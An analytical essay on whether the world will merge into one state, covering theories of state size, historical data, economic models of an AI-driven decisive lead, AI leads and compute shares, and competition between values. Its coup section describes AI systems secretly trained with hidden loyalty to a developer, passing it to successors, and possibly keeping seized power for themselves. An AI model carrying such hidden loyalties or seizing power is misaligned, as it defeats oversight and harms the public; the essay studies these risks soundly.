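In *The Size of Nations* (2003), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offer an explanation for the new states. A large country can spread the cost of an army, a parliament and a tax office over more people, and its businesses have a bigger home market. But the more people it contains, the more they disagree about language, religion and policy. The best size for a country balances these benefits against the disagreement.

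A simplified version of the theory gives the cost per person of living in a country of P million people as

(F + M) / P + d × P

F is the fixed cost of government, M is the loss from having a limited home market, and d measures how fast disagreement grows with population. The cost is lowest when the population P, in millions, is the square root of (F + M) / d. If F is 100, M is 300 and d is 1, the best size is 20 million people. If free trade lets businesses sell abroad as easily as at home, M falls to zero and the best size falls to 10 million, so the same world would divide into twice as many countries.

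The timing fits loosely. Fairly few countries became independent in the 1920s and 1930s, when tariffs were high, and many did after 1945, as trade opened up. But most colonies wanted independence for reasons that had little to do with tariffs. Small countries also favour open trade because they depend on it, so the growth in their number probably also helped to open up trade.

If the theory is even partly right, it weakens the case for a world state. Open trade gives a country of five million much of the benefit that used to come from being large. Peace has a similar effect, because a small country that nobody threatens does not need a large army. A return to high tariffs would make larger countries more attractive, but a few big blocs could provide most of the benefits of size. The theory favours a single state mainly if people come to need something that only the whole world can provide,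 such as protection from a weapon that anyone could build.

Norms about conquest have changed too. In a review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch regrets that it does not discuss the norm since 1945 that states should not take one another's territory. He observes that no large state has grown substantially since then, apart from a few mergers, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. Russia has broken the norm in Ukraine, but the land it has seized there is less than 1 per cent of its own area. Still, eighty years is a short time compared with five thousand, and the norm could disappear along with the powers that uphold it.

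### Why Europe stayed divided after Rome

Division can also last much longer than eighty years. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel notes that Rome at its height ruled at least three-quarters of Europe's people. In the fifteen centuries since Rome fell in the west, no state has ruled much more than a fifth of the continent's people for long.

In China, by contrast, empires kept re-forming. In Taagepera's tables, the main Chinese state shrank to about 0.8 million square kilometres in 907, when the T'ang dynasty fell, but had recovered to 3.1 million by 980 under the Sung.

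Scheidel examines the rulers who might have reunited Europe, from the emperor Justinian in the sixth century to Napoleon, and asks how much of history would have to change for each to succeed. He concludes that none came close. Kings in western Europe could no longer tax land to pay for a standing army, as Rome had. Lords, bishops and towns had soldiers and money of their own, and popes could side against any emperor who became too strong.

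Geography made Europe harder to unify. Mountains and seas split it into several rich regions, none of which could easily dominate the rest. Most of western Europe also lay far from the steppe, the grassland across the middle of Eurasia. Chinese rulers on the northern frontier had to raise large armies to face its nomadic horsemen, and they often used those armies to unite the country.

Europe and China had similar technology for long periods, yet Europe stayed divided while China repeatedly reunified. This is a serious problem for any general law that states grow larger over time. The world as a whole looks more like Europe, with several rich regions, wide oceans and many well-armed governments that collect their own taxes. But the comparison is limited, because aircraft and satellites have made distance less of an obstacle than it was for medieval kings, and Europe's divided states went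 on to build the largest overseas empires in history.

### From a few states to one

Even a reliable trend towards fewer states need not end in a single state. The formula that gives one state in the year 3800 gives half a state around 4140, which is impossible, so the decline must stop at some point. It could stop at one state or at five. The table compares Taagepera's area curve with the same curve raised by five throughout.

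| Year | Taagepera's curve | The same curve with a floor of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | 389,000 | 389,000 |
| 600 BC | 4,065 | 4,070 |
| AD 1000 | 194 | 199 |
| AD 1995 | 29 | 34 |
| AD 3800 | 1 | 6 |

The actual values have differed from the curve by a factor of up to ten, so no evidence from the past can distinguish a future that ends in a world government from one that ends in a permanent balance between a handful of powers. The data therefore do not show that the world will stay divided.

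Taagepera gives one reason why the largest states might stop growing in area. Past empires often set size records by claiming thinly populated land, such as the steppe under the Mongols and the Canadian tundra under the British. States have now divided up all such land except Antarctica. A future state could break the record only by absorbing populated places that already have governments, by force or by agreement.

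*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes research on cities, which seem to reach a maximum size and stay there until something new lets one of them grow past it. States may behave similarly. If so, the date when a state next outgrows the limit depends on a future invention, and averages over five thousand years are little help in predicting it.

Some writers support the trend with an analogy from biology. In Assadi's account, life began with single cells, followed by simple bodies such as sponges, then complex animals, then ant colonies and wolf packs. The highest level of organisation has risen over time, as it has in human societies, so one might expect it to keep rising until it includes everyone.

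Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that, at least since the very beginning of life, no organism has ever included all the others. The analogy arguably supports him, because bacteria still live in enormous numbers despite the evolution of large animals. The largest units can therefore get larger for billions of years without leaving only one.

The growth of societies may also depend on rivalry. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* discusses a theory in which selfish individuals do better than altruists within a group, but groups of altruists defeat groups of selfish people. War between groups would then favour the habits that hold large societies together. A world state would have no outside enemies, so this kind of selection could neither finish integrating it after the last merger nor keep it in good order.

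No world state has ever existed, but this is weaker evidence against a future one than it seems. For most of history, no ruler could have sent an order around the world, let alone enforced it. A world state has been practical for at most a century or two of the past five thousand years.

All this evidence comes from one planet, and the cases are not independent. Light cavalry changed the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC and had the same effect in China four hundred years later. According to *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth*, empires in East Asia and in the region from western Asia to the Mediterranean grew and declined in the same periods from about 500 BC to AD 1500. If these changes had a common cause, such as climate or pressure from the steppe, the two regions do not provide two fully independent pieces of evidence.

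Single events can also overwhelm a trend. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 wondering whether one state would rule the Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were Persia and Byzantium, but the state that did so was founded by followers of Islam, a religion that did not yet exist. According to Taagepera's figures, that state grew from 50,000 square kilometres in 622 to 11 million in 720.

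States much larger than any in the ancient world have become normal, and they will probably remain so for a long time. Taagepera calculated that even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Canada lost Quebec, China lost Tibet, and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region, the effective number of states by area would stay below 30. The record suggests that a return to thousands of small powers is unlikely. But a world with a few giant states can remain competitive, as the Cold War showed.

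### Why size is a poor guide to tyranny

These studies measure how much land and how many people a state controls, but not how it treats its people. Taagepera deliberately ignored changes of regime, so Russia under Nicholas II and Russia under Lenin count as the same state in his tables.

There is also no obvious link between size and tyranny today. Of the six largest countries by area, Canada, the United States, Brazil and Australia are democracies, while Russia and China are dictatorships. India, which has more people than any of them, holds competitive elections. Most great empires were autocracies, but this does not show that size was the cause, because most of the small kingdoms they conquered were autocracies too.

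The way large states formed is more worrying. Conquest created most of the largest ones, including some that later became democracies. Carneiro overstated the point when he said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily, since the American states accepted a federal government in the 1780s and Tanganyika and Zanzibar merged in 1964. But if a world state formed by conquest, as most large states have, most of its people would start out on the losing side of a war.

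Alesina and Spolaore's theory supports the same conclusion, because it predicts that democracy tends to produce more and smaller countries than dictatorship does. A dictator gains from ruling a larger population because he can tax more people, and he can ignore many of their disagreements. Voters who dislike a distant government can demand their own. If that holds for the whole world, the spread of democracy would make a world state less likely to form, and a world state that formed anyway would be more likely to be a dictatorship.

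## Whether one state or group could gain a decisive technological lead

If past trends continue, a world state is many centuries away, but that projection leaves out the possibility of one power suddenly gaining a decisive lead. A decisive lead is a technological or economic advantage large enough for one actor to dominate all others combined. If AI gave a state or company such a lead, the world could go from many powers to one within a few years.

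### How much faster the leader would have to grow

A country with 15 per cent of the world's output produces about 0.18 times as much as everyone else together (15/85). With 95 per cent, it would produce 19 times as much (95/5). To get from one to the other, its output relative to everyone else's must rise about 108-fold. If g is the gap between its growth rate and everyone else's, both expressed as continuous rates, the number of years this takes is

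T = ln(108) / g ≈ 4.68 / g

| Growth advantage per year | Years to go from 15% to 95% of world output |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 234 |
| 10 percentage points | 47 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 |

China shows how hard this is at ordinary growth rates. Between 1980 and 2010, its economy grew roughly 6 or 7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, one of the longest spells of rapid growth on record. Its output rose about sevenfold relative to everyone else's, far less than 108-fold, and its growth then slowed as it caught up with richer countries.

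A state with a weapon that nobody could defend against could dominate without producing 95 per cent of world output. Economic growth still matters without such a weapon, because a country could outgrow the others without attacking anyone.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether AGI could open gaps this large. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, at fairly steady rates, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots. These would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

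In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years, an output of

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else has 40, and k is 0.001, so that they begin by growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. (The numbers are imaginary.)

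| Years from the start | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Little changes for ten years, and then the leader comes to produce almost all output within a few more. By the last row, its output is doubling about every six weeks. Two months later the formula gives an infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down. The result depends on whether growth slows before or after the leader has pulled away. Forethought thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of world output, and finds it plausible that mature technology could allow doublings within weeks.

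Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. A country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest if the others traded with one another. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise this share, as the industrial revolution raised Britain's eightfold, and that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

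No country could easily cut itself off from trade, either. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for AI research (Stanford HAI, 2026). Forethought replies that a leader with over half of world output could survive a break in trade. If everyone's output fell to a third, the leader would still have the same share. It could also reduce its dependence gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate terms that kept it ahead. But Forethought treats all output as interchangeable, and a country that lost its supply of chips might lose what made its growth accelerate.

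Forethought finds the spread of technology a harder problem, because followers can copy a leader's discoveries instead of making their own. They can take apart a robot or a phone, hire people who know how it works, steal designs, or train their own AI on answers from the leader's AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, by itself made similar systems easier to build.

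The leader's own companies would also help its rivals. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn large sums by advising, say, German manufacturers on how to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots, and the next generation that they built, would be in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, the manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

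To stop this, a government would have to forbid sales that made its own country richer. Forethought doubts that today's United States would make such an effort against other democracies. It thinks the most likely route is for a bloc of the United States and its allies to extend existing restrictions on chip exports so that it outgrows authoritarian countries. The bloc would contain many governments, so it would not be a world government unless its members later merged or one of them came to dominate.

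Members of a bloc might also fear being excluded next. Among 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

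Forethought deliberately leaves out war, which is the largest gap in its argument. Powell's work on shifts in power suggests that a nuclear-armed state that expected to become irrelevant within five years might threaten force while it still could. A leader could outgrow the rest of the world peacefully only if its rivals failed to notice, trusted its promises, or thought war would be worse for them than falling behind.

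A country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of the energy in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country might produce 90 per cent of world output when people learned to capture the rest, and take 90 per cent of that energy. Its rivals could later copy all its inventions and still be far poorer. The first advantage in space may come from rockets. In a discussion published by Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service.

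### AI research done by AI

A lead could grow faster still if AI improved itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version, researchers first automate AI research. A company could then run huge numbers of copies of an AI researcher, and more efficient software would let it run even more copies on the same chips.

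Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the one after that takes less than 7. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the next takes 15 months and progress slows down. In this simple model, progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

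In the faster case, ten doublings take about 45 months, and the last five take less than nine months. A rival who follows exactly the same path but starts six months later is at first only half a doubling behind. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the rival has completed just under six, so the leader's software is about 16 times as efficient.

Several things could prevent a decisive lead. Researchers have to test ideas, and large tests need chips, which better software does not supply. If the tests take as long as before, a thousand times as many researchers will mostly be waiting for results. Efficiency must also reach a limit eventually. The rival might not need to repeat the leader's work, because it could copy what the leader had learned.

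However, automating research might make copying harder. A company now has to trust hundreds of employees who understand its methods and can take that knowledge to a competitor. If AI systems did all the research, very few people would know those methods. Forethought's expectation that technology will spread depends partly on whether research is automated in this way.

A lead in software also has to become a lead in the physical world. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions about automated research often rely only on AI getting more capable, without seriously examining how hard the promised technologies are to build. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

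The difficulty is clearest for a single company. In Forethought's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months and the machines can double their own number every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion. If they double only once a year, the company needs more than eight years to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated that machines would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and thought the company would probably fail. It later judged success more plausible, because AI that had already improved itself could design better machines than the first AGI could. The company's government would also have to allow this growth, and would have strong reasons not to.

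### Taking over a state from inside

A small group might do better to seize a government than to compete with one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would make this easier. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order or reveal a plot. If a coup needs 100 people, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 5 per cent (0.97 to the power of 100). If AI could replace all but five of them, that chance would rise to about 86 per cent.

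According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of this work, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also at risk. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. Davidson and colleagues describe three sources of danger:

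- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Unlike soldiers, the systems would not refuse an illegal order unless somebody had designed them to.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A developer could train AI systems to serve him secretly while they appeared to work normally. If armies and ministries then bought the systems, he would control them from the inside. Systems like these might pass the loyalty on when they helped to design their successors.
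- **Exclusive access.** A few people at the leading AI project could use capabilities that nobody else had, for instance to plan the takeover or to break into military networks before anyone could prepare a defence.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson distinguishes a military coup, in which plotters take control of existing armed forces, from a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle courts, elections and other limits on his power one at a time. The elected leader has the easiest start, since he already commands the army and can present each step as lawful. A private group would have to build its force without the existing military noticing.

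Some protections are familiar from other dangerous systems. A state could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one developer's hidden instructions would not affect all of it. It could also require several officials to approve important orders, and have independent inspectors test the systems before the army used them. But an elected leader who controlled the inspectors could weaken these rules, and inspectors might miss a loyalty that the developer had hidden well.

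Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, so the evidence consists of arguments about future systems and comparisons with ordinary coups. There is a strong argument that AI could remove the need for many helpers, which has always limited what plotters can do. It is less clear that the plotters could trust their AI, because systems capable of seizing a country might also be able to keep it for themselves.

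A coup would give the group control of only one country, but it matters to the economic argument because a dictator with obedient AI could stop profitable exports that a democracy would allow. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading AI state has a 10 per cent chance of suffering a coup, and that the chance of it trying to outgrow the rest of the world is 60 per cent after a coup and 10 per cent otherwise. The total chance of an attempt is then 15 per cent (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1), and two-fifths of that comes from coups. A decisive lead would therefore be more likely to belong to a tyrant than the frequency of coups suggests.

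### Why the nuclear monopoly did not lead to world rule

The one close historical test of what a state does with a monopoly on a devastating weapon is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States also produced more than a quarter of the world's output and had the strongest navy and air force. It did not impose a world government, even though Bertrand Russell and others wanted it to use its advantage to force other countries to disarm.

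The American advantage in nuclear weapons was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble them, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry them. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but it did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of western Europe.

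Ruling the world would also have needed soldiers to police cities, since bombs could only destroy them. But the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, because families wanted their relatives home.

American leaders expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

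Finally, the US government did not want a war of conquest. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, though it intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. A few US officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm. President Truman's government rejected this, and NSC 68, a major policy paper of 1950, noted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

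It is hard to tell which reason mattered most, because they all favored the same choice. If the lack of bombs was decisive, we can learn little from the case about a country with overwhelming military AI. If restraint was decisive, we can learn more, but only about governments that have to answer to voters, since Stalin might have behaved differently if he had had the only bombs.

AI could remove some practical obstacles. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and AI-controlled machines could serve as the police and administrators that a conqueror lacks. AI might also help its owner build better AI, an advantage that nuclear bombs did not offer. But a leader today would face rivals who already had nuclear weapons. It would need to find and disable nearly all of them, and one failure could lead to the destruction of several of its cities. No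 recent lead in AI has lasted nearly as long as the four-year American nuclear monopoly.

### How long AI leads last

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 models held it in turn until June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, for 98 days.

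These figures overstate how often one company overtook another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before its own o1 replaced it, so the company held first place for 194 days in a row. Some changes at the top were also too small to mean much. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the uncertainty range for each covered more than ten points.

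Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon capabilities become widely available. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer delay of six to seven months, estimated in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

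All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A decisive lead would depend on a company's best model, which it may not have released, so the true gap could be larger.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China differ more. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 153.2 in May 2026, about what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. Yet Stanford's AI Index concluded in 2026 that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March (Business Today, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because a rival in a fast-moving field can be close in score and still several months behind.

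How much a seven-month lead matters depends on the speed of progress. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be, in whatever quantity is doubling, if the follower stayed exactly seven months behind.

| Time the leader takes to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 24 years (growth of about 3% a year) | 1.02 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 5 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

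At present rates of economic growth, a country seven months behind the leader is almost level with it. If AI ever made output or military strength double every month, a seven-month lead would be a 128-fold advantage. A country with 15 per cent of the world's output would need to grow only 108-fold relative to the rest of the world to reach 95 per cent. The short leads among today's AI models are therefore reassuring only if progress stays fairly slow or followers catch up more quickly when it speeds up.

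### Who has the computing power

The American lead over China is much larger in chips than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It thinks the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

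Some chips get through the American export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. A change in American policy could have a larger effect. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

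A country's share of the world's AI computing power can change quickly, because most of that computing power is new. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months provide about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold. A country that could not buy chips for two years would fall far behind, but one that gained access to them could catch up quickly.

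No single company is close to a monopoly on AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. But the leaders are adding computing power faster than the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent and kept quadrupling their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Epoch offers this only as an illustration and expects growth to run into limits, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

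These numbers make a lead by the United States, or by a few American companies, more plausible than a Chinese one, but they do not show that the lead would be decisive. Most of the American chips belong to competing companies, and a government that wanted to use them for a single purpose would first have to take control of them.

### Measuring the speed of AI research

The case for a sudden lead depends most on whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is hard to measure. Companies can count how much of their code AI writes or how many research tasks it leads, but neither number directly measures the speed of research. If coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, research goes only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent still takes as long as before. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Research would go five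 times as fast if AI did 80 per cent of all the work instantly, and 100 times as fast if it did 99 per cent.

The companies also choose the measures, collect the data and have an interest in the result. Even people without such an interest can misjudge their own speed. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved too much since then for the trial to show how useful it is now, but the trial does show why a company's impression that its research has sped up needs an outside check.

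Epoch AI's capabilities index provides a rough test of whether AI has already started a strong feedback loop in its own development. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. A strong feedback loop might be expected to make the line curve upwards. But a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of research or wealth, and the companies were adding computing power quickly throughout the period. A steady line could therefore hide a speed-up from AI that offset the growing difficulty of research, and it would not reveal anything about models that the companies kept to themselves.

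## Whether competition destroys what people value

If no state or company gains a decisive lead, several powers will probably go on competing. That would be a dystopia only if the competition destroyed what people value. In Bostrom's scenario, software minds lose their music and perhaps their consciousness, and in Hanson's, settlers use up the galaxy's resources. Both outcomes occur because those who care about anything besides winning fall behind, but they may not have to.

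### Contests that agreement can and cannot end

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two versions of this fear in a 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?" In the first, a contest leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. The usual example is an arms race, which ends if the rivals find a way to trust each other. Carlsmith is optimistic about many of these contests because nobody in them wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

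In the second version, good values are a handicap. Carlsmith's example is competition with "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose two groups of settlers take 50 stars each, and each burns 30 of them trying to travel faster than the other. If one group wants to fill its stars with happy people and the other with paperclips, both would gain by agreeing to slow down, since each would have 50 stars to use instead of 20. Locusts would gain nothing from the agreement, because they want to burn stars.

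An agreement might still limit the damage. A war would use up the locusts' resources too, so they might accept a border. But they would keep burning everything on their own side and cross the border as soon as they stood to gain from it.

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not distinguish these cases clearly enough. The fish farm owners in Alexander's story all want clean water, so a rule against pollution would benefit them all. But somebody would have to impose a rule against locusts by force.

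### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out a principle that would make the second kind of contest harmless. The principle is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence usable for almost any purpose, such as money or computing power.

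The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and the extra mark could only help.

Someone who wants to make people happy and an AI that wants to make paperclips both need energy, machines and protection from attack. They can make the same investments and build the same weapons until the end, when one builds homes and the other builds paperclips. If goals don't affect how well anyone can compete, people with good values who start with 70 per cent of the world's resources can expect to finish with about 70 per cent, however fierce the competition is.

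Christiano assumed the principle for the sake of argument and discussed ways it could fail. One is that people want things besides influence over the distant future. If an AI has 1 per cent of all resources and spends everything on gaining influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 per cent that way, the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss and thought a majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

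Wei Dai replied to Christiano that even a single loss of this kind could eliminate much of the universe's potential value. He added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI adviser that respects their mistaken wishes will not correct the mistake. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI with very broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that its user could control later. The user would not need to know which business to start.

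Carlsmith listed several other ways the assumption might fail. Good people may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals do both. They may also have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans, who need air, food and mild temperatures. A rival made entirely of machines could scatter and hide. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, whatever their merits. Caution could also be a handicap, since a group that spends ten years considering whether it should settle other galaxies may fall behind one that leaves without considering the question.

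The best strategy might even require suffering or tyranny. Good people who copied it would then be creating what they wanted to prevent. Carlsmith notes that the success of liberal countries over the past century does not rule this out, because they have competed against only a few of the political systems that could exist.

Advantages may offset some of these handicaps. People who refuse to lie may find it easier to attract partners, and a bad competitor might also have rules it will not break. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose whichever imaginary rival would do best against good values. The strategy-stealing assumption probably doesn't hold against every possible rival, but it needs to hold only against those that actually arise.

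No locusts exist today, but competition could produce them gradually. People who want money for what it can buy sometimes come to want it for its own sake. If such people accumulate more of it, and if others copy them or descend from them, the population could come to resemble locusts without anybody planning it. However, there may be no single most competitive kind of being. Carlsmith observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A competitive world might therefore keep many ways of life, each suited to different conditions or opponents.

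### Competing now and enjoying the results later

Good people might avoid the handicap by waiting. In a 2013 essay, Christiano argued that the future would probably be much more altruistic than the present, partly because people who care about the long run have more reason to save. If two equally rich families earn 5 per cent a year on their investments, but one spends nothing and the other spends enough that its wealth grows at only 3 per cent, the first will be about 47 times as rich after 200 years. But a patient tyrant would benefit from saving just as much as a patient altruist.

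The researcher Carl Shulman applied the idea to space in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to create rich and happy lives, while the "Locusts", whose name Carlsmith later borrowed, only want to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also travel at nearly the maximum possible speed and create the happy lives afterwards. If the two civilisations divided space evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as a future in which the Eudaimonians had everything.

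The argument depends on how much of their resources the Eudaimonians would have to use to keep up with the Locusts. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds little speed. Reaching 99.9 per cent of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy as reaching 99 per cent, and makes a ship less than 1 per cent faster. Over a billion light-years, however, the faster ship arrives about 9 million years earlier, so the Eudaimonians could not ignore the difference. If keeping up took 1 per cent of each galaxy they reached, they would have 99 per cent left for living, but if it took nine-tenths, they would have only a tenth.

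They would also have to keep what they took. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent, and so expected unchecked locusts to destroy about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about this, since nobody has ever fought a war in space.

A deeper problem with waiting is that the people who compete now have to pass on what they gain to successors who still share their values. To keep up with their rivals, they may need to redesign themselves many times or hand over control to new kinds of AI. Checking that each successor is loyal takes time and resources. A group that does not care what its successors value can skip the checks and try riskier designs.

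Suppose the careless group doubles its resources in every generation, while the careful group grows only 1.9-fold because it spends the rest on checks. After 100 generations, the careless group's descendants will have about 170 times as much. They may have little in common with their ancestors or with one another, but competition can select whichever of their values are most useful. The careful group's checks may also be imperfect. If 1 per cent of its resources pass to disloyal successors in each generation, only 37 per cent will still be in loyal hands after 100 generations, even if the disloyal successors grow no faster than the loyal ones.

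History offers some support for this reply. Countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies spread their founders' language and laws across continents. A country that founded colonies only when it was sure it could control them would have founded fewer. The most powerful societies today are also not the ones that try hardest to make everybody think alike.

But digital minds could make loyalty much easier to secure, since a copy starts out with the values of its original. Checking a successor's loyalty takes a lot of effort mainly when the successor has to differ from its predecessor. If technology eventually reaches a limit, new designs will stop bringing any advantage, and patient groups can keep the designs they trust. The argument for patience is therefore weakest during any long period of rapid change before that limit.

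### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the future through ordinary business and politics on Earth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI tried to seize power. Economies, cultures and governments now serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of these systems can function without human work and thought. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

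Markets supply what people want because people have money, which most of them get by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI can do the work better, a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which would bring the takeover closer. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so people could feel richer than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

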